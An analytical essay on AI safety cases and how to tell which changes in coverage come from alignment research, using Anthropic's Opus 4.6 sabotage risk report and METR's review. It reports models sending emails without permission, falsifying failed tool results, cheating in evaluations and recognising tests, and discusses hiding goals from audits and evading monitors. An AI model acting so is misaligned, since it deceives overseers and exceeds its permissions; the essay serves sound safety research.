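# Changes in which AI systems can be argued safe: separating alignment research from other causes

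## What it means for an AI system to be covered by a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that an AI system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Most writers on the subject call it a safety case, a term from older engineering fields. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and defence, aerospace and car makers later adopted them. Companies in such industries had usually shown that a product followed a set of design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. In a safety argument, the developer has to start by presuming that the system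 is unsafe and give reasons for thinking otherwise.

Around 2024, researchers began adapting safety arguments to frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Part of their appeal is that they reach a conclusion about a particular system. With enough of these conclusions, one can ask how capable a system can become before nobody has a good argument for its safety. Some people treat the answer as a measure of progress in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Alignment research does affect the answer, but so do better testing, tighter security and changes in company policy.

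### System, setting and risk bar

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites a Ministry of Defence standard under which the developer must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Such a claim is incomplete until the developer names the system, the setting and the acceptable level of risk.

The system is usually more than a trained model. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, count the surrounding software and people as part of it. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the system would include the millions of running copies, the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing how the company deploys it. In 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was released without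 the relevant safeguards, and only to a small number of trusted partners. An argument for Fable 5 that relies on the blocking safeguards does not apply to Mythos 5, where the company would have to rely at least partly on its choice of partners.

The setting includes who can use the system, how they access it, for how long and under what conditions. Buhl and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that anyone with a free account can use online, while an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The hypothetical developer also allows for improvement after release, with one buffer for a year of better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps) and another for a substantial amount of further training. Once progress exceeds those buffers, the argument lapses, even if nobody has changed the system itself,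 and the developer must write a new one.

The risk bar is the highest level of risk at which a system counts as acceptably safe. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe during the deployment period, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues require the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in ten million per year. Both figures are illustrative and the harms differ somewhat, but for a one-year deployment the bars differ by a factor of 10,000. A system with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster that fits both descriptions during that year would meet the first bar by a factor of 100 and miss the second by the same factor.

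Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates risk in words rather than numbers. It calls the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its systems add, given the risk other developers' systems already pose, and the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. The choice of measure affects comparisons over time, because under a limit on added risk, a system can become acceptable when a competitor releases something equally dangerous.

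People can agree on a safety standard and still disagree about how confident an argument should make us that a system meets it. In 2025 Anthropic's alignment blog described an approach called Bumpers, in which a developer sets up about six checks and works by trial and error, expecting that no model in the relevant range can defeat all of them at once. The post's author concedes that this largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. Given the same evidence, someone who accepts Bumpers as sufficient will judge more systems safe than someone who does not.

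Safety engineers also object to when AI safety arguments are written. Feakins and colleagues observe that an aircraft engine is fit for use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. They argue that AI researchers tend to write safety arguments for the finished system, based on its developer having looked for problems and found none. If so, the usual argument contains little record of which design choices made the system safe, and anyone who wants to assign credit has to reconstruct it.

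### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant, might be in jail, or might not be a person who steals. Or the head of the security company may have vouched for the diamond's safety.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is too weak to cause the harm in question in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. Most of the evidence comes from tests of dangerous capabilities.

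A safeguards argument, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, accepts that the system or a malicious user might cause harm if unrestrained, but holds that monitoring, isolation or other outside measures prevent it. The argument deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that some models and some users will pursue the most effective harmful strategy available to them. A red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, looks for such strategies and tries them against the safeguards. The red team's failure is good evidence of safety only if the team is about as resourceful as a real adversary. The developer must also keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secure, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the safeguards.

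In a trustworthiness argument, the developer argues that the system would not try to do harm, even if it could. The evidence is good behaviour across a wide range of tests, plus some reason to expect the same behaviour after release. The system may behave differently if conditions in use differ from those in testing, for example because users collectively put more effort into getting round the rules than the testers did. Inputs too rare to appear in testing may also appear in deployment and trigger catastrophic behaviour. Clymer and colleagues discuss two possible replies. A developer might argue that the system could cause a catastrophe only if it were deliberately behaving well while it waited for an opportunity, and then show that it isn't doing this. Or the developer might look inside the model for signs of whether it represents its own actions as harmless. Clymer and colleagues expect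 both approaches to need fundamental research advances, so alignment research is clearly needed here.

Deference to AI advisors is the most speculative of the four arguments. Suppose developers have used a trustworthiness argument to establish that an AI advisor is honest and judges safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers do. Its opinion that another system is safe is then evidence, much as an expert's opinion is for a regulator.

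Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments to arguments based on safeguards, then trustworthiness and eventually deference as systems grow stronger. Their ratings help explain this order. They rate arguments partly on scalability, which is how powerful and useful a system can become before the argument stops applying. A "moderate" rating requires that the argument work for systems that automate at least half of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. A "strong" rating requires that it work for systems whose combined output humans can no longer reliably assess. Inability arguments get the top rating for strength, meaning the confidence they can give. They get the bottom rating for scalability because a system able to do half of an economy's cognitive work could probably also do dangerous things, such as earning money and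 copying itself across the internet. No argument they rate gets full marks on scalability, strength and practicality together.

In 2024 AISI wrote that capability tests were still enough to address the most severe risks from existing models, such as an irreversible loss of human control, but that nobody could yet build full arguments for much stronger models. By February 2026, Anthropic's argument about sabotage by Opus 4.6 combined several kinds of support. The company cited its experience with earlier models, its internal monitoring and security controls, and an alignment assessment that had found no dangerous, consistently held goals. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate that assessment. So the argument that the model is trustworthy depends on a claim that it lacks a capability. If a later model could fool its assessors, an equally clean assessment would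 be much weaker evidence. The order that Clymer and colleagues predict is therefore best read as a shift in emphasis, because the newer kinds of argument still include the older ones.

### Coverage and two ways to measure it

Coverage is the set of systems, each in a stated setting, for which someone can make a sound safety argument. A sound argument needs true premises as well as valid reasoning, so a published argument is only evidence of coverage. Outside review makes that evidence stronger. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), for example, released Anthropic's pilot report on the risk from misaligned models together with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

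Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) makes its main argument about Claude Opus 4 and closes with the conditions under which that argument extends to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 meets these conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 do not, so the argument does not cover them, though someone might still make a different one that does.

Two measures are easier to follow over time than a set of systems. Reach is the highest capability level at which someone can soundly argue that a system is safe. Frontier coverage is whether a sound safety argument exists for the most capable system of the day. The frontier is covered when its capability level, *F*, is no greater than the reach, *R*, provided both are measured on the same scale and for the same kind of setting and the same risk bar.

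That rule assumes that an argument that works for a strong system also works for every weaker one. Developers sometimes reason this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its assessment partly on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. The company adds that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This second ground is necessary because a weaker model with worse tendencies could be more dangerous than a stronger one.

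Reach can grow while the frontier loses coverage, as in this invented example. In year 1, the frontier is at level 38 and inability arguments work up to level 40, so they cover the frontier. Over the next year, researchers develop techniques that extend the reach to level 55, but developers build a system at level 60.

| Case | Frontier (*F*) | Reach (*R*) | *R* − *F* | Frontier covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
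| Year 1 | 38 | 40 | 2 | Yes |
| Year 2 | 60 | 55 | −5 | No |
| Year 2, if developers had stopped at 50 | 50 | 55 | 5 | Yes |

The frontier has gone from covered to uncovered because its capability rose by 22, to 60, while reach rose by only 15, to 55. The rise in reach looks like an excellent year for safety research, but it is little comfort to someone worried about the systems that exist now, since the strongest of them is not covered.

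The last row of the table changes only the developers' behaviour. They stop at level 50, so the frontier is covered with the same techniques. Anyone who judged the year's research by frontier coverage alone would call it a failure in one case and a success in the other. Reach is a better measure of what the techniques achieved, but it can also change when the techniques don't. For example, a company would immediately extend its reach by adopting a looser risk bar.

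### Carlsmith's safety range

Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) offers the nearest existing framework. It places a developer's AI systems on a single scale of capability. The developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far, and its safety range extends to the most powerful system it can develop or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. The upper end of the range is close to what reach means for a single developer.

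Three factors decide whether the developer succeeds. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation tracks where the range ends and where the frontier is, using capability tests, forecasts and safety arguments. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or pause development when going further would be unsafe. Carlsmith compares this to an expedition into a dark cave where toxic slime coats parts of the rock. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. In the invented example, the techniques that raised the reach from 40 to 55 are safety progress, and stopping at level 50 is restraint.

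Safety progress in this sense is broader than alignment research. Carlsmith includes work on an AI system's motives, but also work to limit what it can do and to protect the wider world against attack by it. In his model, risk evaluation mainly tracks an existing range of safe systems, but better evaluation can directly increase the number of systems covered by a safety argument, since a system may be safe for some time before anyone can show that it is. He notes in a footnote that making systems safe and understanding when they are safe are closely tied.

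A developer can withhold a model without slowing development. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plan in August 2026 to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly. The company's frontier had still advanced under Carlsmith's definition, which includes systems a developer has built but not released. The decision affected the setting in which Anthropic had to argue that the model was safe. In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by a single actor, such as a company that uses its lead over rivals to do safety work, from collective restraint through regulation or treaties. A company that stops alone can keep its frontier within its own range while the world's frontier advances.

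The word "able" makes the safety range ambiguous. It could refer to the strongest system that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right by the best current understanding. Large organisations do not do everything right in a new field, so it could instead refer to what a company with ordinary coordination problems could manage. It could also refer to what this particular company will manage with its present staff and habits. Suppose that, with the same techniques, the range ends at 55 for the perfect developer, 48 for the realistic one and 42 for the actual company. A system at level 50 is then inside the range only on the first reading. If the company drills its staff to respond properly to alarms, the end of its actual range might rise from 42 to 48 without any new technique. An observer who used the actual range one year and the perfect developer's the next would record a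 gain of 13 levels when nothing had changed.

Carlsmith anticipates part of this by listing, among the complexities he leaves out, the standard for being "able" to do something safely and the possibility that a developer who could proceed safely will choose an unsafe way. He also holds that the model works for any fixed safety standard, such as a given probability of failure. But fixing that probability does not specify how competent the developer is assumed to be. A safety argument has to make this explicit, because the developer's own conduct is part of the setting. If the argument depends on staff reading every alert within an hour, it applies only to a company whose staff do so, and somebody has to produce evidence that they do. A person may still describe an idealised company, but others can then see the description, and a comparison between two years has to use the same one for both.

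Even a fair comparison doesn't show why coverage changed. Research can contribute directly to a safety argument. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explains how AISI's alignment team starts from the claim that a model is safe to use on some range of problems and breaks it into sub-claims that researchers can work on. In his example, developers train the model through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The safety argument then needs a debate procedure in which honesty is the stable outcome, and evidence that training reached such an outcome. If researchers supply both and the safety argument succeeds as a result, there is a strong case for crediting their work with the change in coverage.

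Other changes in coverage have less obvious causes. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, where it had previously said very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. On that account, Anthropic became less confident even though no alignment technique had stopped working. Coverage can also grow indirectly, for instance when a company tightens its security or restricts a model to fewer users.

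## Listing the premises and what each one depends on

To work out why coverage changed, an assessor first needs to write out the safety argument as premises, label each one by what it depends on, and check which ones the conclusion doesn't need. Each premise should be a single statement that could be false while the others stay true. "The model is well behaved and closely monitored" is two premises, because the monitoring could lapse while the model continued to behave well.

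Safety engineers already do something similar when they repair an old argument. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide a safety argument into requirements, evidence, context and the reasoning that joins them. They draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. When someone challenges a piece of evidence, the engineer follows the branches upwards to find the claims that rely on it. An assessor who wants to explain a change in coverage can use the same tree, but also has to ask what caused the challenge.

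### Six labels

Some premises rest on a limit on capability, meaning the model can't do the thing in question. Others rest on evidence about propensity, which is what a model tends to do. A premise can also depend on a safeguard such as monitoring, or on the terms of release, which here include the developer's own use of the model. Developers often appeal to experience with similar earlier models. Finally, a premise can depend on the choice of risk bar, which is easy to leave off the list because it is a decision rather than a finding.

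*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different classification, meant for people building an argument. It sorts claims into three types and evidence into seven families, including empirical results, expert judgment and data from real use. A benchmark score and a staff survey fall into different families, but someone tracing causes might group them together, since both can support the claim that a model is too weak to do something, and a stronger model would undermine both. Lee and colleagues expect their categories to overlap, and the six labels overlap too. For example, "Monitoring would catch this model" needs two labels because it depends on both the monitoring and the model's limited skill at evading it.

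### Deleting one premise at a time

A premise is load-bearing if the safety argument can't reach its conclusion without it. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar uses the same term for the assumptions on which a plan's success most depends. He distinguishes this from vulnerability, which is how easily events could overturn an assumption. For example, a plan for a dinner for two depends on the other person being free, and that assumption is more vulnerable with a first date than with your spouse on their birthday.

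An analyst can find the load-bearing premises by deleting each one in turn and checking whether the rest still support the conclusion at the same risk bar. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a nuclear reactor's control system that must respond in under 5 seconds. An analysis of the code puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. When engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool, they can delete the 2.7-second figure and keep the conclusion, because even the slowest test response left more than half the allowed time unused. The argument is still weaker than it was, since it now depends on the tests alone.

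Tracing a change through an argument tree shows only what it might affect. Kelly and McDermid leave it to the engineer to decide which of those effects are real, and *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of the literature, finds that existing methods flag more parts of an argument than a change affects. Someone who applies the deletion test mechanically could call every premise load-bearing. It helps to ask how much removing a premise raises the risk, and whether the risk then crosses the threshold.

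The test also misses any premise that nobody has written down. Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders, who may notice assumptions the planners no longer see.

### Changes in the world, in knowledge and in the bar

Kelly and McDermid hold that challenges to a safety argument come through its context, evidence or requirements, so there are three kinds of change to look for.

A change in the world alters the system or its surroundings. British trains had a buzzer to warn drivers who passed a signal at danger. If it sounded too often, drivers might learn to cancel it without thinking, and an argument that relied on their attention would fail even though the equipment was the same. A change in knowledge leaves the system as it was. The reactor was just as fast after engineers found the flaw in their timing tool. A change in the bar alters what counts as safe enough. Aviation regulators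 added a requirement about thrust reversers after one deployed in flight on a Lauda Air aircraft, which then crashed.

For AI, a more capable model is a change in the world. If a better test reveals what an existing model could already do, that is a change in knowledge. A company that used to require "very low" risk and now accepts "low" has changed its bar.

Alignment research can change either the world or what we know about it. A new training method may produce better-behaved models, while a new audit may show that existing models were already well behaved. Changing the bar is never a research result, although research may have influenced the people who changed it. According to Kelly and McDermid, an engineer can repair a damaged argument by weakening the requirement, restricting the context, finding more evidence or changing the design. The first two can restore coverage the same day,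 without any research.

### The argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is a good case to practise on because the company sets out most of its premises openly. To support its "very low but not negligible" risk rating, it makes four general claims and considers eight pathways to catastrophe, which range from quietly doing poor safety research to influencing government decisions. The short names and labels in this table are not Anthropic's.

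| Claim | Content | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently | Earlier models, propensity |
| Assessment | The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Propensity |
| Concealment | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Capability limit |
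| Execution | Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult while the safeguards are in place | Capability limit, safeguard |

To support the expectation claim, Anthropic points out that people had used its earlier models widely, including for important work, without seeing warning signs of such goals. It also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to score the company's training environments from 0 to 100 for how far they might reward the pursuit of power or broad influence on the world. None of the environments it managed to score got more than 18. Models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned mostly misbehaved inconsistently or confessed quickly. Anthropic warns that this kind of reasoning won't work for every future model, because it relies on experience with a similar model that is not dramatically less capable.

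The assessment did find that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission, such as sending emails to finish a task, and sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic thinks a simple drive to complete assigned tasks adequately explains this behaviour, and sees no evidence of a further goal that the model would try to hide.

That reading depends on the concealment claim, since a clean assessment is weaker evidence if the model could fool its assessors. A short calculation shows how much weaker. Let *p* be the probability of dangerous goals before the assessment. Let *a* be the chance of a clean result if the model has no such goals, and *b* the chance of a clean result if it does. After a clean result, the probability of dangerous goals is

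*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

This example uses invented values of 5 percent for *p* and 95 percent for *a*. If a model with dangerous goals would pass only 5 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of such goals from 5 percent to about 0.28 percent. If it could hide its goals well enough to pass 95 percent of the time, *b* would equal *a*, the probability would stay at 5 percent, and the assessors would learn nothing from the same clean result. Even a one-in-five chance that such a model can hide its goals this well raises the probability after a clean result from about 0.28 percent to about 1.3 percent.

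Anthropic supports the concealment claim in two ways, one of which relies on evidence of the model's weakness. Opus 4.6 made careless errors, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, and Anthropic doubts that a model this unreliable could keep a secret across many tests. When testers told it to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main one, it succeeded less than a fifth of the time.

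The other evidence is about how well the assessors detect problems. In one exercise, an automated auditor caught 7 out of 10 models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly. In another, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the audited models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and researchers worked hard to hide the bad trait in only one of the company's major exercises.

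The concealment claim depends on how far the assessors' skill at finding what a model hides exceeds the model's skill at hiding it. Better auditing widens this gap, and more capable models narrow it. "Capability limit" is still the right main label, because the claim will fail if models improve and auditing doesn't.

### What the deletion test finds

The invented numbers extend to all four claims. Suppose a model with dangerous goals has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with the execution claim in place and a 50 percent chance without it. Someone who deletes the expectation claim has no reason to think dangerous goals unlikely, and so starts by assuming a 50 percent chance of them. The bars are 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent.

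| Deleted | Chance of dangerous goals | Chance that they lead to catastrophe | Risk | Below 0.1%? | Below 0.01%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28% | 1% | 0.003% | Yes | Yes |
| Expectation | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | Yes | No |
| Assessment | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | Yes | No |
| Concealment | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | Yes | No |
| Execution | 0.28% | 50% | 0.14% | No | No |
| Concealment and execution | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | No | No |

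When the claims are removed one at a time, only the execution claim is necessary to meet the looser bar, while all four are necessary to meet the stricter one. Whether a premise is necessary therefore depends on the bar as well as on the argument, so an assessor who compares two years should run the test at the same bar in both.

The last row matters most for capability. A model that became good enough at deception to fool its assessors would probably also be better at evading monitors, so one advance could remove both claims. In the example, losing both multiplies the risk by about 900. Kelly and McDermid similarly advise engineers to base separate lines of argument on independent kinds of evidence, so that a single failure does not defeat them all. It is therefore worth deleting all the premises that share a label together, as well as each premise alone.

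Anthropic reaches a similar view without numbers. It says that its argument for most pathways depends on its prior expectations, alignment findings, safeguards and capability findings, and that a substantial change in any of them could increase the risk substantially. It also rates the factors that reduce risk on each pathway. It rates lack of propensity "strong" on three pathways (diffuse underperformance on safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and influencing government decisions) and "moderate" on the other five. It never rates monitoring and related safeguards above "moderate".

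Simply counting these ratings would overstate how much the safety argument depends on propensity. Anthropic says it lists a capability limit as a factor only when the limit directly stops the model from following a pathway. More often, the limit works indirectly, by giving the company confidence that a simple monitor or an alignment assessment would catch bad behaviour. Anyone using the ratings to assign credit has to count that indirect dependence too.

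### Labelling the conditions for reuse

Anthropic ends with a list of thirteen claims that a later model could invalidate, and gives an example of what would call each into question. Dewar would call these examples signposts, which are events that show planners an assumption has failed or is close to failing. The table below condenses the claims and assigns each a label and a kind of change. Several of the claims mention fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

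| Condition | Example of what would undermine it | Label | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors have audited every new model in wide use | The company widely deploys a newly fine-tuned model | Propensity | World |
| Anthropic knows of no further dangerous goals | A new audit reports serious problems | Propensity | Knowledge |
| The audit can find dangerous goals in models up to the level of Opus 4.6 | A study shows that such a model can get past the full audit | Propensity | Knowledge |
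| Capability tests can detect skills that would defeat the audit | A new method more than halves a model's failure rate on a sabotage test | Capability limit | Knowledge |
| The model has no new abilities that cast doubt on the audit | Reasoning improves by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress | Capability limit | World |
| The model is about as capable as its scale and training suggest | Scores on risky tasks peak early in fine-tuning, then fall for no clear reason | Capability limit | Knowledge |
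| Many forms of monitoring show how the model behaves | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility in a relevant setting | Safeguard | World |
| The model has no new abilities that cast doubt on the safeguards | Its skill at subtle harmful action rises dramatically | Capability limit | World |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | A model does nearly all the important work in one area, without close expert review | Terms of release | World |
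| Security makes software backdoors difficult | Staff find that a similar model can insert a lasting one | Safeguard | Knowledge |
| Security makes it difficult to copy out the model's weights | Staff find that a similar model can do so | Safeguard | Knowledge |
| No major government relies heavily on a Claude model for high-stakes decisions | Credible evidence of such reliance appears | Terms of release | World |
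| Progress is gradual | A new model has five times as much reinforcement learning, or gains equal to a fivefold increase in computing power | Earlier models | World |

Four of the thirteen conditions depend on capability limits and three on propensity. Alignment research can directly affect the three about propensity, for example by producing an audit that works on stronger models. It can do much less about the condition that progress is gradual, which is included because Anthropic can infer less about the next model from its experience with the current one if the jump between them is large.

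If frontier models kept improving at the pace of early 2025, the reasoning condition could exclude a model released three months later from the argument, however well it behaved. Anthropic would then have to investigate further and offer new evidence. The argument would not cover the new model because of a capability gain, so blaming a failure of alignment research would be a mistake.

Six of the conditions can fail because of new discoveries, some of which would also affect the case for Opus 4.6 itself. For example, if researchers showed that a model at its level could get past the whole audit, that case would weaken immediately, even though neither the model nor its setting had changed.

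None of the thirteen conditions concerns the risk bar. The company could decide to tolerate more risk and extend the argument to stronger models without triggering any of them. An assessor has to look for that change in the wording of the conclusion and in the policy behind it.

### METR's review

METR began an external review on 11 February 2026, with access to the unredacted text and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion and with the assessment and execution claims, and mostly agrees with the expectation claim. Its verdict on the concealment claim is "uncertain". Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although METR reports that the process led it to rephrase only one minor issue.

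A reader can accept the assessment claim and still doubt the concealment claim. The assessment claim is only that Anthropic looked for dangerous goals and found no evidence of them, which leaves open whether the search would have found such goals if they existed.

One of METR's two major objections is that the assessment may not be sensitive enough, partly because models can recognise that they are being tested. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did, though it had not checked the two models in identical ways. METR doesn't take the cheating as a strong sign of consistent hidden goals, but it suspects that the assessment missed other misbehaviour, possibly including some that is more serious.

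This objection weakens the argument most on the pathways the deletion test would predict. METR gives weaker agreement to three of the eight pathways, the same three on which Anthropic rates lack of propensity as a strong factor. The argument has relatively little other support on those pathways.

METR also objects that Anthropic offers very limited evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 can do on its own. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so those tests could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR points out that five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. It worries that the follow-up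 put pressure on them. If it did, the safety argument depended on a capability limit supported largely by a few answers that had changed under pressure.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns another part of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, raises the same doubt about a staff survey. It cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

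Given these doubts, METR's agreement with the overall conclusion needs some other support. Part of that support is that, by the time of the review, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. METR says it would otherwise have been less confident, but doesn't say it would have disagreed. This record therefore strengthens the conclusion, though the conclusion may not depend on it.

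They are evidence about propensity and capability that did not exist on the day of release. A reviewer who judged the same argument on that day might have been less willing to accept it, even though the model and everyone's research were the same. Anthropic recognises that this evidence is limited, because a model could in principle decide that it can't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months after release. Anthropic finds this very unlikely for models at the current frontier.

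METR also found a missing premise, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model on a large scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards and so give the model more opportunity for sabotage. Anthropic had included this premise in its 2025 report. Dewar warns that organisations can lose track of assumptions they once stated openly, and this omission may be an example. The premise belongs under terms of release.

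After Anthropic revised its text, METR reviewed the version of 3 March under the same title, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR raised its verdict on the expectation claim from "mostly agree" to "agree", having dropped its objection that the original text focused on reinforcement learning when misalignment could also come from earlier stages of training. The model was the same, so the argument had improved but the model's alignment had not. The concealment claim stayed at "uncertain", which suggests that it needed evidence that rewording could not provide.

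### What counts as alignment research

Once the premises have labels, someone still has to decide which improvements to credit to alignment research. A narrow definition covers work on models' goals and how to verify them, while a broad one also includes monitoring, capability testing and security.

Researchers define alignment research differently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists alignment, control and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) as separate kinds of work, and treats AI security as a related field. This is narrower than the narrow view above, which would count interpretability when researchers use it to check a model's goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, gives a chapter each to risk assessment, development, control and societal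 resilience. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recounts a much broader definition from Ji and colleagues, in which "forward" alignment is the training of aligned systems and "backward" alignment covers evaluating and governing them.

The choice of definition can greatly change how much of the gain is credited to alignment research, even among people who agree about what happened. In the invented year when techniques raised the reach from level 40 to level 55, suppose that better audits of models' goals account for 4 of the 15 levels, better monitoring for 6, tighter security for 3 and better capability tests for 2. On the narrow view, alignment research produced 4 levels, or 27 percent of the gain. Counting monitoring as well raises this to 10 levels, or 67 percent. On the broad view, alignment research produced all 15.

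It therefore makes sense to fix the definition before labelling the premises, and to report the narrow and broad figures side by side. A useful name for the broad figure is technique progress, meaning a gain in coverage caused by better methods for making models safe or showing that they are safe.

A further problem is that people use the word "alignment" for different goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish making systems do their tasks reliably, preventing harm to society, and preventing AI systems from taking over. They argue that work towards one goal can set back another. For instance, reducing a model's tendency to make things up makes it more reliable, but may also make a misaligned model more competent.

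Work that many people would call successful alignment research could shrink coverage. In the argument for Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic treats the model's careless errors as evidence that it couldn't hide bad goals. A researcher who eliminated those errors would improve alignment in the sense of reliability, but would also remove some of that evidence.

Some premises fall outside even the broad view. Anthropic counts it as a moderate protection that governments tend to adopt new technology cautiously and give AI models limited responsibilities, but safety researchers didn't bring that about. The model's weakness isn't a research achievement either, although measuring it well may be.

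Safeguards can also improve without new research. METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of internal coding sessions from a sample to nearly all of them. If Anthropic did this with its current monitor, it might be able to argue that a stronger model was safe. The gain would come from spending more on an existing method, so it would not count as technique progress even on the broad view.

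## When inability arguments stop working

In the argument for Opus 4.6, the premises most likely to fail over time are those about what the model can't do, because Anthropic and its competitors are trying to build more capable models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) observed that developers largely relied on such inability arguments at the time, whether or not they stated them. By 2026 some of these arguments had failed and others had become hard to support.

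### The standard argument

Clymer and colleagues break an inability argument down into six premises:

1. A red team has worked out how users, or the AI system itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted them, for example if anyone could download the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful ones. A model that can't do the proxy tasks can't carry out the harmful strategies either.
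3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks throughout its deployment, even if it learns from use or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and AI systems it stands in for.

It would be dangerous to test directly whether a model can develop a bioweapon, so developers use proxy tasks, and might ask it basic questions about bioweapon development. To test whether a model could support itself on the internet, they might ask it to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs.

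Goemans and colleagues apply the argument to cyberattacks. They start with the attacks that demand the least skill, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. In their main example, someone with no technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system. Depending on the attack, the developer might test the model alone, with some human oversight, or as an aid to people. The argument holds if the model never raises an attacker to the next tier. The developer also has to show that the exercises are good proxies and that the testing followed best practice. The template has room for "defeaters", explicit statements of how a claim could be false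 despite the evidence for it.

This approach doesn't work for new kinds of attack, since developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of. Under the template, the developer instead watches for new attacks after release, revises the safety argument if any appear, and responds effectively. So even a textbook inability argument has some premises that depend on safeguards and the terms of release. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model later, so it has to think further ahead about what could go wrong.

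### How the premises fail

An inability argument fails most obviously when a new model passes the proxy tasks. The model may still be unable to carry out the harmful activity, which is usually harder than the tasks. But the developer has lost its reason for calling the model safe, and has to find harder tasks that the model still fails. Each new set is closer to the harmful activity, and eventually no tasks are left that are both safe to run and too hard for the model.

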